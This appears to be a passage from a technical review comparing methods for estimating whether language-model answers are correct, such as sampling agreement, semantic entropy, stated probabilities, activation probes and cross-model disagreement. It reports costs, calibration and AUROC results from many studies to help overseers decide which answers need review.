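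Each additional sample from a reasoning model requires another full chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the benefit of extra samples for three open-weight models on 17 sets of questions. They drew ten samples per question and repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them at random.

The costs in the table are illustrative, based on an assumed price of $10 per million tokens and 4,194 tokens per sample. That token count is the average for reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

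| Samples | Standard error at a share of 0.7 | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sciences | AUROC, humanities | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 | $0.21 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | $0.34 |

Outside mathematics, each extra sample added about 2 percentage points of AUROC up to five samples and less than 1 point after that. In mathematics, the gains shrank more slowly. Two samples do poorly partly because they can only agree or disagree, so many answers get tied scores. Del and colleagues improved on this by averaging agreement with the probability the model stated. With two samples, this raised AUROC to 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in the other sciences and 0.749 in the humanities, better than agreement alone with eight samples.

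With more samples, the estimated probability keeps getting more accurate after the ranking has stopped improving. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used agreement to predict how often a model would get each question right over many attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier score averaged over seven sets of questions improved from 0.116 with five samples to 0.105 with ten and 0.096 with twenty. But for another model, the score on one set worsened from 0.127 with five samples to 0.141 with twenty.

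Five samples are therefore a reasonable number for ordering a review queue, and ten to twenty are better if the overseer needs the probability itself. The cost depends heavily on answer length. At the assumed price, ten samples cost about 42 cents for a GPQA question but only 6 cents for a grade-school mathematics problem, where the reasoning models averaged 610 tokens. Judging four options separately, as Müller and colleagues did, multiplies the cost by four. Grouping free-text answers also takes time. In the experiments for *SENECA*, generating the answers took an estimated 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, and grouping them took about three days on an ordinary processor.

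### The same mistake in every sample

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, giving an agreement of 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues said that semantic entropy doesn't detect such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 15 times out of 15. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

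The low figures follow almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues chose the questions, since an answer that never varies can't look more uncertain than a right one. They also sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes unanimous answers more common than at 1. More worryingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but errors that repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. Measuring agreement may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

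Since more samples can't remove these errors, the overseer has to use questions with known answers to measure how often unanimous answers are correct. If a model answers 600 such questions unanimously and gets 50 wrong, agreement of 1.0 means about a 92% chance of being right.

### Changing the wording and the model

Some errors recur across samples only because every sample uses the same prompt. To expose them, an overseer can write five versions of the question and draw two samples from each, instead of ten from one version. If the answer changes with the wording, the model may have misread the question or picked up on an irrelevant detail. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, for example, rewording one question corrected most of the simulated experts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method but didn't test it. The new versions must keep the original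 meaning, or a correct change in the answer will look like instability. The check won't catch a misconception that the model repeats in every wording.

Asking other models can expose some of those errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score by measuring how much a model's answers differed in meaning, on average, from those of a panel of models. If one model always answers 1998 and another always answers 1999, each agrees perfectly with itself, but comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples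 from one. The five models came from different developers and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that required combining several facts and by 0.13 on translation. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than guessing.

Disagreement between models was most informative when a question had one right answer and the models tended to phrase it similarly. It was least useful for summaries, because good summaries of the same article can differ widely. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that a panel member could help even if it was less than half the size of the model being tested, although larger members helped more on trivia questions.

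A second model can also check an answer without generating its own. For example, an open-weight model can estimate P(True) for a closed model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the tokens in the first model's answer, which takes much less computation than sampling.

These checks fail when the models share a misconception. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to agree more often if they are more accurate or share characteristics. Choosing models from different developers isn't always enough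 to avoid this. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

An overseer should therefore test a possible second model on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure. It draws five samples from each model and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, for 25 pairs. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer four times and the right answer once, while the other gives the same wrong answer three times and the right one twice. Both answers are right in two pairs, and 12 of the remaining 23 pairs share the mistake, so the measure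 is about 0.52. Of two equally accurate candidates, the one with the lower average across many questions is the better check.

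## Asking the model to state a probability

Asking a model to state a probability takes one short request, which uses far less compute than drawing ten samples. But the number changes with how the overseer asks for it.

### Two studies from 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether chat models trained on human preferences could state useful probabilities. They compared the stated probabilities with the rate of agreement among ten sampled answers, because many closed models didn't return token probabilities. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on trivia, compared with 0.078 for agreement. The gap was small on science exam questions, where the errors were 0.201 and 0.219. Better prompts often cut the error of stated probabilities to half that of agreement or less.

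*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results from five models, including GPT-4, on tasks such as arithmetic, professional law and business ethics. The models mostly stated probabilities between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, but were right much less often. Better prompts could reduce ECE considerably, but it remained difficult to separate right answers from wrong ones, and no method was consistently best.

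Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers used different standards. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities beat agreement, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether they matched accuracy. Stated probabilities can beat agreement and still match accuracy poorly. In Tian and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated probabilities beat agreement but had an ECE of 0.35.

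### Words, numbers and scales

Tian and colleagues also let models choose from phrases such as "likely" and "almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. Using phrases instead of numbers lowered GPT-4's ECE on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.148 but raised it on trivia from 0.024 to 0.051. After recalibration, the Brier scores on the science questions were 0.165 for numbers and 0.170 for phrases, so the choice matters little to an overseer who has known answers to recalibrate with. Without known answers, numbers are simpler because nobody has to decide what probability "likely" stands for.

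The usual scale runs from 0 to 100, but models use few of the values on it. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that each of six recent models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those.

They then tried other scales on the same six models and on the older Llama 3 8B. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well they could, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means the ratings do as well as they could. A scale of 0 to 20 beat 0 to 100 for all seven models, raising efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gain is modest, but changing the scale takes no extra work. A scale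 of 0 to 5 was too coarse.

Moving the ends of the scale doesn't make models spread out their answers. On a scale of 60 to 100, answers still clustered near the top, and on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73, models tended to give round numbers. Dai and Wang's prompt labelled the ends "no confidence" and "absolute certainty", so a reply of 19 out of 20 is a confidence rating, and an overseer would need to recalibrate it before reading it as a 95% probability.

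### When to ask, and in which call

An overseer can ask for the probability in the same reply as the answer, in a second turn of the conversation, or in a fresh call. Tian and colleagues compared the first two. When GPT-3.5 gave a single answer, asking in a second turn worsened calibration on all three sets of questions: ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia, from 0.234 to 0.340 on science and from 0.389 to 0.431 on misconceptions. When it gave two candidate answers, the difference disappeared on trivia and shrank on the other two sets.

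Xiong and colleagues proposed a fresh call, in which the model is given the question and a "possible answer" in a new chat and asked how likely that answer is to be correct. They reasoned that people notice other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The analogy may not hold for models. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, models did worse at judging their own answers, and in a fresh call the model is still judging its own answer, even though it isn't told who wrote it.

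Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before it answered did not help much either. On the science questions, Tian and colleagues found that ECE fell only from 0.340 to 0.323, while the Brier score after recalibration worsened from 0.268 to 0.296. Results differ for later models trained to reason.

### Several guesses, or a full distribution

Tian and colleagues got the largest effect by asking the model for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most likely one. This cut GPT-4's ECE on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.056, but the improvement was entirely in calibration. After recalibration, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.185 with four guesses and 0.165 with one, so an overseer who can recalibrate would have done better by asking for one guess.

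In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked the model for a probability for every possible answer. For open questions, the model lists candidate answers and puts the remaining probability on "None of the above". The table gives Brier scores for GPT-4.1. The last column shows the score from always stating the model's overall success rate.

| Questions | Share right | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution | Always the base rate |
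|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 94% | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.06 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 80% | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.16 |
| Facts to combine (HotpotQA) | 68% | 0.291 | 0.232 | 0.208 | 0.22 |
| Clinical cases (MedCaseReasoning) | 66% | 0.284 | 0.248 | 0.211 | 0.23 |
| Hard medical exam (MedXpertQA) | 40% | 0.559 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.24 |

On four of the five sets, a single stated number was worse than the constant. The full distribution beat the constant clearly on MMLU-Pro and narrowly on HotpotQA and the clinical cases, but was still worse on the hardest exam. Besides improving calibration, the distribution raised AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.715 with a single number to 0.812. The method uses more tokens because the model reasons about each candidate. Wang and colleagues found that longer and more detailed instructions did not produce the same improvement, so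 the improvement seems to come from requiring the model to divide probability among the candidates.

Psychologists reduce overconfidence in people by asking them why they might be wrong, and Tian and colleagues cite that research as the inspiration for asking models for several guesses. A model can name a rival answer without arguing against its first one, so their results don't show how much a request for counterarguments would help. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prompts for self-criticism might improve calibration, but doesn't test any. An overseer can measure the effect by asking the same questions with and without a request for counterarguments.

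### How the number arises inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether a model computes its confidence only when a prompt requests it, and whether the number it states merely reflects the probability of the answer's tokens. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes evidence on both points. A model computes its confidence while writing the answer, stores it at token positions next to the answer, and retrieves it when it has to state a number. The stored information also explains variation in the stated number that token probabilities don't, so the number doesn't merely reflect them.

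*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that on questions where the model's stated number was hardly better than guessing, probes of its activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the information is inside the model but the stated number doesn't reflect it.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When a model answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how much its preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They concentrated on cases where this preference dropped sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than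 in the correct one.

A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

Adjusting ten of these components while the model produced its rating cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one set from 0.570 to 0.020, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A milder adjustment gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so the stronger one seems to have improved calibration partly by reducing useful differences between the ratings of different answers. The method requires access to the model's internals. The evidence comes from two small models, apart from one check on a model with 7 billion parameters.

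### The model's own ability or general difficulty

A low stated probability could mean that this particular model is likely to fail, or just that the question looks hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate the two by comparing 20 models on six sets of questions. They asked each model to say yes or no, for example to whether it could answer a question without seeing a background passage. If models know their own abilities, a model that says yes should tend to outperform one that says no on the same question.

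The relation was very weak, averaging 0.037 for general-knowledge questions on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among models of similar accuracy, it disappeared on every question set except one of mathematics problems. On that set, it appeared mainly in comparisons between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, and Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded.

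They also asked individual models the same question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict correctness. For GPT-4o on mathematics, this gave an AUROC of 0.630, while averaging the judgments of all 20 models gave 0.742. An overseer who wants to know whether a question is too hard for one model may do better to ask several others.

The text around a model's judgment can be more informative than the judgment itself. On legal questions, a Gemini Flash model's yes replies had an AUROC of 0.474, no better than chance. A simple classifier that used features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as the number of hedges and words like "stuck", reached 0.788, though it had to be trained on questions with known answers. These experiments used yes-or-no judgments, mostly about whether a model could answer, so they may understate how informative a percentage given after an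 answer is.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of reasoning models. According to Moran and Whiting, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also found that confidence becomes more accurate through the chain of reasoning, but interpreted this as a genuine ability to calibrate. Moran and Whiting consider it ordinary problem-solving. For an overseer, this distinction matters less than how much accuracy improves and how much computation that takes, since a model that has to solve a problem to rate its chances saves no computation compared with one that simply answers.

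Reasoning models can be much better calibrated than chat models. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. They calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. Stated and true probabilities correlated at 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. Several of the chat models were also smaller or older, but there was still a gap between two models from the same developer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3.

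ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, offer a cleaner comparison, because they ran one model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one. The high setting scored 0.121, so extra reasoning had stopped paying off.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model about effort or ability may predict its failures better than asking about confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from coding to translating proverbs, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took, and their ability to do it. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best scale for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average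 of 7 to 10 percentage points. That figure slightly overstates the gain, because the best scale was chosen after the results were known.

Effort did best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did best on tasks that mainly required recall. The advantage over confidence shrinks with a better confidence prompt. For a small version of GPT-5.2, ability had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as confidence obtained by asking for four guesses. For two open models, effort still did much better than confidence.

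Bhattacharyya and colleagues also applied Murphy's decomposition, and effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. The calibration result depends on how they converted ratings into probabilities, since an effort of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. An overseer would have to fit that conversion on questions with known answers. Combining the scales also requires fitting, because a plain average of all seven lowered AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.12 compared with confidence alone, while a fitted combination raised it by 0.05 to 0.17.

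Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than the difficulty of the question. This doesn't contradict Moran and Whiting, because we can't tell from a stronger model's lower average rating which questions it will get wrong.

Asking a model to assess a task before attempting it can help it decide when to decline. On hard tasks, when the prompt only allowed it to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer. The share rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence and to 39% when it considered the effort required. For Gemini 3 Flash, none of these prompts changed the figure by more than about half a percentage point.

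### How recent models do

*ConfidenceBench* has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model has no access to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The prompt defines 25 as a pure guess. Of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing at 25% confidence. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind Google's previous generation.

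A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the volunteer got fewer answers right, about 70% against 83% for Gemini, and so faced more uncertainty. The skill score, which measures improvement over always stating one's own success rate, was about 50% for the volunteer and 28% for Gemini. One person is a small sample, but the volunteer's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than Gemini's did, despite the similar Brier scores.

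In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on work closer to what an overseer might delegate. Each model answered 41 questions three times each by searching a folder of financial documents, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but was right 83% of the time. The table shows the results of a harder version, in which the folder also held irrelevant documents. Its last column shows how many of a model's mistakes an overseer would find by checking every answer with confidence below 90.

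| Model | Average stated, answers at 90 or more | Share of those right | Answers below 90 | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% | 5 | 4 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 80% | 11 | 10 of 31 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97% | 78% | 22 | 10 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% | 37 | 14 of 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 92% | 37 | 16 of 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94% | 93% | 47 | 27 of 32 |

Qwen3.8-Max made more mistakes than GPT-5.6-sol, but most of them could be found using its stated probabilities. Checking 47 of its answers at random would have found only about 12 mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol's stated probabilities hardly varied, so they were nearly useless for finding its mistakes.

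The gaps in the table are probably somewhat too large. Sánchez later found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as a date in a different format. In a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 fell from 72% to about 50%.

### Why the questions matter so much

Sánchez also gave five of these models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% on average and was right 97% of the time, while Fable 5 stated 89% and was also right 97% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz and Fable 5 looks underconfident, but Fable 5 was better calibrated on the documents. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated probability barely changed between the two tests, so whether it matched the model's accuracy depended on how hard the questions were.

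Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measured this directly by changing only the margin allowed for a guessed age, with narrower margins making the question harder. With a margin of one year, models stated 34% on average when the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Averaged over all the study's question sets, the models stated 88% and were right 79% of the time, but easier questions could have made the same models look underconfident.

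The mix of questions affects resolution as well. *ConfidenceBench* mixes calculations that most models get right with facts that no model could know, so a model can score well just by telling them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place there, yet in Dai and Wang's tests it was right on only 79% of the answers it rated at 100. An overseer whose questions all come from one kind of work can't count on such easy contrasts, and should test the model's stated probabilities on past cases from that work.

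## The three methods compared on the same questions

A model's stated probabilities can look good on one set of questions and poor on another, so testing each method on different questions can't show which is better. Several studies have tested two or three of the methods on the same questions, but their rankings differ.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Every score in a comparison has to refer to the same answer as the right-or-wrong label, which Kim and Kang call the alignment rule. This rule is easy to break by accident because agreement is usually measured for the most common of ten answers, while a stated probability refers to the single answer the model gave with it. When those answers differ, the two methods predict different outcomes. The analyst can avoid this by fixing one answer per question and counting the share of samples that match it.

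If the analyst recalibrates agreement scores but leaves the stated probabilities as the model wrote them, part of any gap in ECE or Brier score comes from the recalibration. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions to tune the methods that needed it, because many sampling measures aren't probabilities and, unlike stated probabilities, have to be converted. They therefore compare sampling methods mainly by AUROC, which recalibration doesn't change as long as it keeps the scores in the same order.

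Extra samples take more compute, and a probe needs labelled examples. These requirements are part of the methods, so an analyst can't hold them fixed and should report them next to the scores.

### An audit of five small models

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe. They preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

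To state its confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table converted the label to a probability. The agreement method compared ten samples drawn at temperature 0.8. The probe read the model's activations before the model began to answer. It was trained to predict whether the ten samples would disagree more than usual, not whether the answer was right.

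All three scores were available for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and the skill score in the last column is calculated from that base rate.

| Score | ECE (10 groups) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
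| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence but a better Brier score. Its extra calibration error raised its Brier score by 0.006, while its extra resolution lowered it by 0.032. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With 15 groups instead of 10, the probe's ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.050, while the ECE of the other two methods hardly changed.

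An ECE of 0.033 is suspiciously low for the stated confidence of such small models, probably because the scores were recalibrated. Ghosh and colleagues don't say explicitly which version of the scores they decomposed. But they describe "calibrated" stated confidence that stays at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations, although the same models, asked for a number from 0 to 100, gave 90 or more 87% of the time. Their appendix also mentions a separate calibration for each combination. The table therefore probably describes an overseer who already has known answers to recalibrate with for each model and each kind of question, and stated confidence would look much worse without them.

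Recalibrating each combination separately also gives every score some resolution that doesn't come from the score itself. Even a constant score would become each combination's success rate, like the earlier lookup table with one rate per topic. Something like this seems to have happened in the audit, where the stated confidence and the probe correlated at only 0.086 before recalibration and at 0.83 afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to differences in difficulty between combinations. The gap of 0.032 between agreement and stated confidence is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because recalibration gave all the scores the same advantage.

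The results did not match the preregistered prediction that agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On all the test questions available for each score, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and chance could explain the differences.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of the five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The preregistered requirement was a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

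| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and labels | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

Part of the problem is that the numbers hardly varied, which leaves little to correlate. The answers in different formats also contradicted each other. Under that scoring rule, a model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90. An overseer therefore can't assume that results from one format hold for another.

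### How much work each score can automate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked what share of a model's answers an overseer can accept without review if at least 90%, 95% or 97% of the accepted answers must be right. They used 10,705 test answers from one small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and 81% of those answers were right.

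Their probe is a logistic regression on the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the answer, trained on about 75,000 graded answers. They compared it with several alternatives:

- the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities
- a probability the model stated along with its answer
- a separate call in which the same model judged the answer
- Laya, an open model built to return probabilities for typed questions such as yes-or-no ones
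- classifiers trained on the same graded answers as the probe, but given only the text of the passage, question and answer

The table includes the text classifier that automated the most answers at the 95% target. The last three columns give the share of answers each score could automate.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated | At 90% right | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
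| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated probability | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

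The stated probability tied for first place on ECE, and the probe ranked near the bottom. But the stated probability was useless for deciding which answers to accept, because it took only 8 different values and no threshold on it produced a set of answers that was at least 90% right. With a target of 95% accuracy, the probe would accept about 6,650 answers, about 330 of which would be wrong, and 43% of the answers left for review would be wrong.

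The raw probe scores were much too low, partly because training had given less weight to right answers. Their Brier score was no better than that of always forecasting the base rate. A two-parameter recalibration function reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and the ECE of every other score to 0.02 or less. After recalibration, the methods differed almost entirely in resolution, and the probe had the best Brier score.

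AUROC doesn't predict the automated share well either. Laya's AUROC is only 0.06 below token probability's, but Laya automates almost nothing at the 95% accuracy target. AUROC is computed over every pair of right and wrong answers, while the share automated at a strict accuracy target depends on whether any wrong answers are among the highest-scored.

The results for token probability depended heavily on which tokens were averaged. Alves and Vermeersch had the model put its short answer in a separate field and averaged over that field alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging over everything the model wrote, including a longer explanation, lowered the AUROC to 0.64.

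The probe had one advantage over the token, stated and judge scores, which was that it learned from labelled answers. But the text classifiers learned from the same labels and reached only 0.80, so the activations must have contained useful information that the text didn't.

More than 98% of the test answers come from SQuAD, a reading task in which the model copies a phrase from a passage. The other 164 are about common misconceptions. On those, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the probe 0.62, but there are too few answers to tell which is better. Alves and Vermeersch then applied the probe to six other question sets without retraining it. Its average AUROC was still 0.82, but even with a newly chosen threshold it could automate only 20.7% of answers at the 95% target. The other methods could automate at most 0.4%.

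Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study. They haven't released their code. They left out sampling agreement because of its cost, so their results can't be combined with those of the Qwen2.5 audit into a single ranking.

### Reasoning models

The largest of these comparisons, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, covers models that reason at length before answering. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on law, medicine, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. They trained their estimators on ten question sets and tested them on six others, so an estimator couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to one question set. The table gives averages over models and test sets for six of the methods.

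| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Probe applied to each stage of the reasoning | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Classifier using token-probability statistics | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Graph network on activations | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.656 |
| Classifier reading the full text | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| The same, with the stages of reasoning marked | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

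A different method came first on each measure. Stated probabilities had the worst ECE and Brier score but the best area under the precision-recall curve. The differences among the trained estimators were mostly small and, more importantly, none of them worked well. An AUROC of 0.67 is far below the 0.88 that Alves and Vermeersch's probe reached on its own reading task, and below the 0.82 it reached on unfamiliar tasks. More complex estimators did no better than simple ones, which suggests to Khanmohammadi and colleagues that the activation summaries they used contain only limited information about correctness.

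They too left out sampling because of the computation it requires. Del and colleagues included it in their tests of three open reasoning models, where stated probabilities were more useful than in the benchmark. With a single answer, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other sciences and 0.685 in the humanities. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts. They also allowed very different amounts of reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens per answer in the benchmark and 60,000 in Del and colleagues' tests.

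### Larger and closed models

Wang and Zhang's evaluation includes two bigger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini. The table compares the AUROC of a single stated probability with that of semantic entropy from five samples. TriviaQA questions require isolated facts, HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and CoQA questions form a conversation about a passage.

| Model | TriviaQA, stated | TriviaQA, entropy | HotpotQA, stated | HotpotQA, entropy | CoQA, stated | CoQA, entropy |
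|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.692 | 0.824 | 0.705 | 0.799 | 0.599 | 0.713 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.668 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.787 | 0.708 | 0.831 | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.693 |

Sampling did best on all three question sets for both Qwen models. For GPT-5-mini, the stated probability did clearly better than sampling on two sets and about equally well on the third, with a fifth as many calls. On TriviaQA, GPT-5-mini's stated probability also had a better Brier score than its sampling entropy (0.081 against 0.132), even though only the entropy had been fitted to known answers. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding scores were 0.471 and 0.214. Each set had 500 questions, and GPT-5-mini got fewer than 60 wrong on TriviaQA, so the size of the gap between its two methods there is uncertain.

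Bigger models do not always state better probabilities. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that on questions about tables, the stated probabilities of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while agreement reached about 0.75. On the same kind of task, the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.81 for stated probabilities but only 0.51 for P(True), although both methods ask the model about its own answers.

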